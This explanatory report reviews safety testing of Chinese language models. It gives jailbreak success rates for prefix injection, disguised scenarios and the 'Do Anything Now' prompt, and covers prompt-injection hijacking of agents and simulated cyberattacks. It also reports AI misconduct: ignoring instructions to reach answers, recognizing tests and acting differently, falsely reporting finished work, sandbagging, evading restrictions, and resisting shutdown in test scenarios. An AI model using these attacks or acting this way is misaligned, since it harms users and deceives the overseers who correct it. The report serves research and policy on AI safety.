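The 2025 crowd test counted successful attacks but not failed ones, so it gives no attack success rate for any product. Independent researchers have calculated such rates by asking many models the same questions. Others have given one model a long task and recorded how far it got. Most of their results suggest that Chinese models are fairly easy to misuse, although a few models resisted particular attacks well.

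### Disguised questions for 38 models

The broadest of these tests came out in July 2026. Dongbi Data, a Chinese data company, and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 high-risk questions about science and technology to 38 Chinese and foreign models. They asked the questions directly and in several disguises:

| Way of asking | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 7.6% |
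| Emotional disguise with examples | 26.5% |
| Emotional disguise | 30.7% |
| Prefix injection | 43.4% |
| Disguised scenario | 51.3% |
| Disguised scenario with examples | 53.8% |

In prefix injection, the attacker dictates the first words of the answer, such as "Certainly, here are the steps", and the model tends to continue from there. An emotional disguise appeals to the model's apparent sympathy, for instance with a family emergency. The examples, which show the model the kind of answer the attacker wants, slightly helped the disguised scenarios but made the emotional appeals less effective, so combining tricks doesn't always help an attacker.

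The most successful method worked seven times as often as a direct request, and 21 of the 38 models refused fewer than half of the requests that used it. The researchers also checked the answers against more than 94,000 scientific documents and 34,000 encyclopedia entries. Of the models' answers, 80.5 percent were fairly reliable, and 55.1 percent were both reliable and at high risk of misuse. Many of the dangerous answers were therefore probably usable, which a count of refusals would not show.

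These averages include foreign models, so 53.8 percent is not the success rate for Chinese models alone. The questions covered only science and technology. Sending questions to a model also can't reveal a server that leaks user records. Dongbi Data drew the scientific documents from its own database, so the test also advertises one of its products.

The state-owned carrier China Telecom scanned six base models, and the best scored 77. The scan's method and the models' names are unconfirmed, so this score can't be compared with Dongbi Data's percentages. It is also unclear whether a model that scores 77 is safe enough for any particular use. China Telecom develops large models itself, so it has a commercial interest in how such tests rank them.

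### Resistance to one attack but not another

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested whether attackers could hijack agents running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu. Hijacking means using prompt injection to get an agent to carry out an attacker's task. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's red-teamers kept adapting their attacks, the model appeared to take longer to hijack than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones.

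*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of GLM-5.2's successor in which the user was the attacker. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

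The two results would be compatible even if they came from the same model, because an agent may ignore a stranger's instruction hidden in an email but still help its own user break into a bank. The crowd test's organizers also treated these as separate problems, which they called prompt injection and improper output.

Old jailbreaks still work on some models. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, tried "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. One failed jailbreak is only weak evidence of safety, because the developers may have trained their models on that famous prompt.

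### GLM-5.3 as an attacker

In October 2026, the AI security company Irregular published tests of GLM-5.3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each scenario, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depended on each other, and recover from failures. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once and refused none of the tasks. In the successful attacks, it used its access to one application to reach services inside the network and coordinated actions on several machines.

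Succeeding "at least once" shows that GLM-5.3 can carry out these attacks, but not how reliably, because a model that usually fails may still succeed if it gets enough runs. A real company's security staff might also notice an intruder and shut it out.

Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical, according to the Reuters story *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

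Other tests put GLM-5.3 closer to the American models. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's own Mythos. Zhipu's own figures showed a wider gap, with GLM-5.3 scoring 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scoring 78.0 percent on a test called ExploitBench, according to Baptista and Chen. The US government estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found a narrowing gap when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

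Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 used memorized code when looking for vulnerabilities, a problem that could affect contests. Irregular inserted vulnerabilities into open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that reviewers examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which could help it notice what Irregular had changed. That test did not forbid this. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to output memorized code, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way.

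Organizers who plant flaws in well-known software might therefore measure an agent's memory more than its skill. They could write new software for the contest or check each agent's log to see how it found the flaw.

Agents in Hong Kong's August 2026 contest also attacked a simulated network. If the organizers had published each agent's log with the name of its model, the contest could have provided evidence similar to Irregular's.

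### Dangers on which the events report little

International discussions of advanced AI often focus on four dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself, deception, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. No Chinese state event is confirmed to have reported results on weapons, deception or loss of control. Hong Kong's contest involved autonomous cyberattacks, but it treated them as a skill to reward rather than a danger.

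| Danger | Closest that a state event came | Chinese research outside the events |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Improper output in the crowd test, with no separate result for weapons | Tests for advice on dangerous chemicals |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Hong Kong's contest for AI agents | Tests in simulated attack scenarios |
| Deception | None confirmed | Tests of strategic deception |
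| Loss of control | None confirmed | Tests of self-replication and of agents that modify their own tools |

Crowd testers may have obtained weapons advice that the organizers chose not to mention. Publishing such a finding would be risky, and even collecting it creates a file of dangerous instructions that someone has to protect. Judging the advice also requires a chemist or biologist. A contest for white-hat hackers is poorly suited to this kind of testing, but a small group of vetted experts could do it in private.

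Deception is hard to test in a contest for a different reason. A model can deceive people without being attacked. Suppose a library's AI agent has to repair 1,000 catalog entries, gets stuck after 600, and reports that it has finished. To find out how often this happens, an evaluator has to run many similar tasks and compare each report with the work the agent did. A contest could reward entrants for finding ordinary tasks that lead an agent to lie, but the judges would need repeated runs to tell a pattern from a single false report.

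Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to AsiaOne. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control.

Chinese officials know about these risks, some of which appear in version 3.0 of TC260's governance framework. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have prepared for some of the risks that worry American researchers. CNA's version of the story (2026), published under the same title, adds that they largely regard AI as powerful but governable. That view may help explain why official tests concentrate on familiar problems. For example, according to Chen, the safety benchmark that an MIIT institute began to build in July 2026 responds to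 concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

### Chinese bodies that study these dangers

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, and brings together Tsinghua University, government-backed research centers and institutes under MIIT. It mainly represents China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025), though it may have taken on more work since then.

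Several of its members do test models, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues report that these evaluations cover risks ranging from content that could harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that their quality is sometimes unclear.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for cyberattack, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines. They also studied agents that add to their own memory and tools, and found that some reused unsafe tools or pursued a reward in unintended ways. They found that reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. An operator would therefore need firmer limits, such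 as requiring approval before an agent installs a new tool.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own benchmark to evaluate more than 20 advanced models. It found widespread weaknesses, particularly on risky independent action by agents, scientific uses of AI, and catastrophic risks.

A single score for such different dangers can mislead. *DeepSight* (2026), which describes a safety-testing toolkit, gives 14 models an overall score for severe risks, and the best and worst are only about 13 points apart. DeepSeek-R1 had the best result on sandbagging, the deliberate hiding of abilities, but the worst on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or hack computers. A weak model can look safe on WMDP because it doesn't know the answers, so the developer's next model may be more dangerous.

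Some of the scientists involved want governments to act quickly. In April 2026, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and leading member of CnAISDA, met Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua and several foreign scientists in London. In a joint statement, they warned that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They also called on countries to work together against biological misuse.

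### Models that recognize a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Neo Research reported in June 2026 that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognizing tests to approaching American models' rate of doing so. The lab used a test, originally from Anthropic, that threatens a model's goals or continued operation in a fictional scenario. For example, a model working as an office assistant might read an email saying that the company will switch it off on Friday, and the testers would see whether it tries to prevent this.

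Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for recognizing that it was being tested, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 percent, compared with nearly 80 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The Next Web writes that the models also changed their behavior when they recognized the test. Neo Research's founder, Clement Neo, said more cautiously in Chow's article that developers' tests might not reflect how a released model behaves.

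The effect could be large. Suppose a model would sabotage its replacement in 20 percent of real cases. If it recognizes 60 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, testers will see sabotage in only 8 percent of all tests. But a model may also suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, and then the result is accurate.

Later measurements vary widely, even for one model. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation setup in about 61 percent of its runs, sometimes mentioning a grader that didn't exist. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, Kimi K3 suspected a test in only 13 percent of hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39 percent of hazardous tasks and 31 percent of harmless ones, so something besides danger also prompted suspicion. Researchers get these figures by reading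 the models' written reasoning, so the figures can miss suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

Test recognition casts more doubt on the events' good results than on their bad ones. If a tester gets a chatbot to reveal someone's address, the vulnerability is real whether or not the chatbot recognized the test. A low number of vulnerabilities is less reassuring, because the chatbot may have responded more cautiously than usual. Crowd tests of live products can be harder to recognize than fixed question banks, because the testers use the same app as everyone else and can make their messages look ordinary.

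### Fixes that don't reach downloaded copies

A developer can fix a jailbreak on its own servers, but not in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, a study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research organization FAR.AI, points out that attackers can reuse the same jailbreak text with many different requests. Once someone publishes such a text, it can keep working on the downloaded copies indefinitely.

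In August 2026, Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, as Baptista and Chen report. Zhipu can verify users on its own service, but not people who run a downloaded copy. Anthropic's later results suggest that the safeguards were still weak despite the delay.

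Large models need expensive hardware, which keeps most people from running one at home. GLM-5.2, for example, has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But other companies can host an open-weight model and sell access to it without the developer's filter. Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) compared the developer's filtered service with another company's unfiltered one. However, Agarwal turned on the model's reasoning only for the developer's service, so the audit can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of reasoning.

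How much an old copy matters depends on who runs it. A hospital wants its model to resist prompt injection, so it has a reason to install a safer version when one comes out. A criminal who wants help with hacking will keep the old version or remove its safety training. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

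The best time to test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities is therefore before its developer publishes the weights. British and American government researchers did this with Kimi K3, which was available as a service from July 16, 2026, and whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by July 27. They found it well below the newest leading models at cyberattack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). China's crowd test examined products already in use, which was too late to protect downloaded copies of any open-weight model behind them.

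### Judging the contests by their purpose

The organizers could fairly reply that these events were set up to find flaws in products and should be judged on that. The crowd test found 104 vulnerabilities that were not specific to large models. Neither Dongbi Data's 313 questions nor a test of deception could have found a server that exposes other people's conversations. Adding tests for biological weapons risks or loss of control might also have diverted hackers from work they do well.

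This is a good answer to the criticism that the events failed, but it is less convincing when an event has a broad title such as "AI security" or a company uses a good result to advertise its model as safe. Customers could easily assume that the four products named in the crowd test's results are safe in every respect. The announcement would have been harder to misread if it had listed the risks that testers did not examine.

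The reply also depends on someone else testing for the more severe dangers. Some researchers in China do this, but the known arrangements leave developers considerable freedom to avoid such tests. For example, ChinAI reports that CAICT's 2026 safety assessments are open to companies that register, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to register. The CAC already requires a safety assessment before a public launch, and it could add private tests for weapons advice and autonomous cyberattack without changing the contests.
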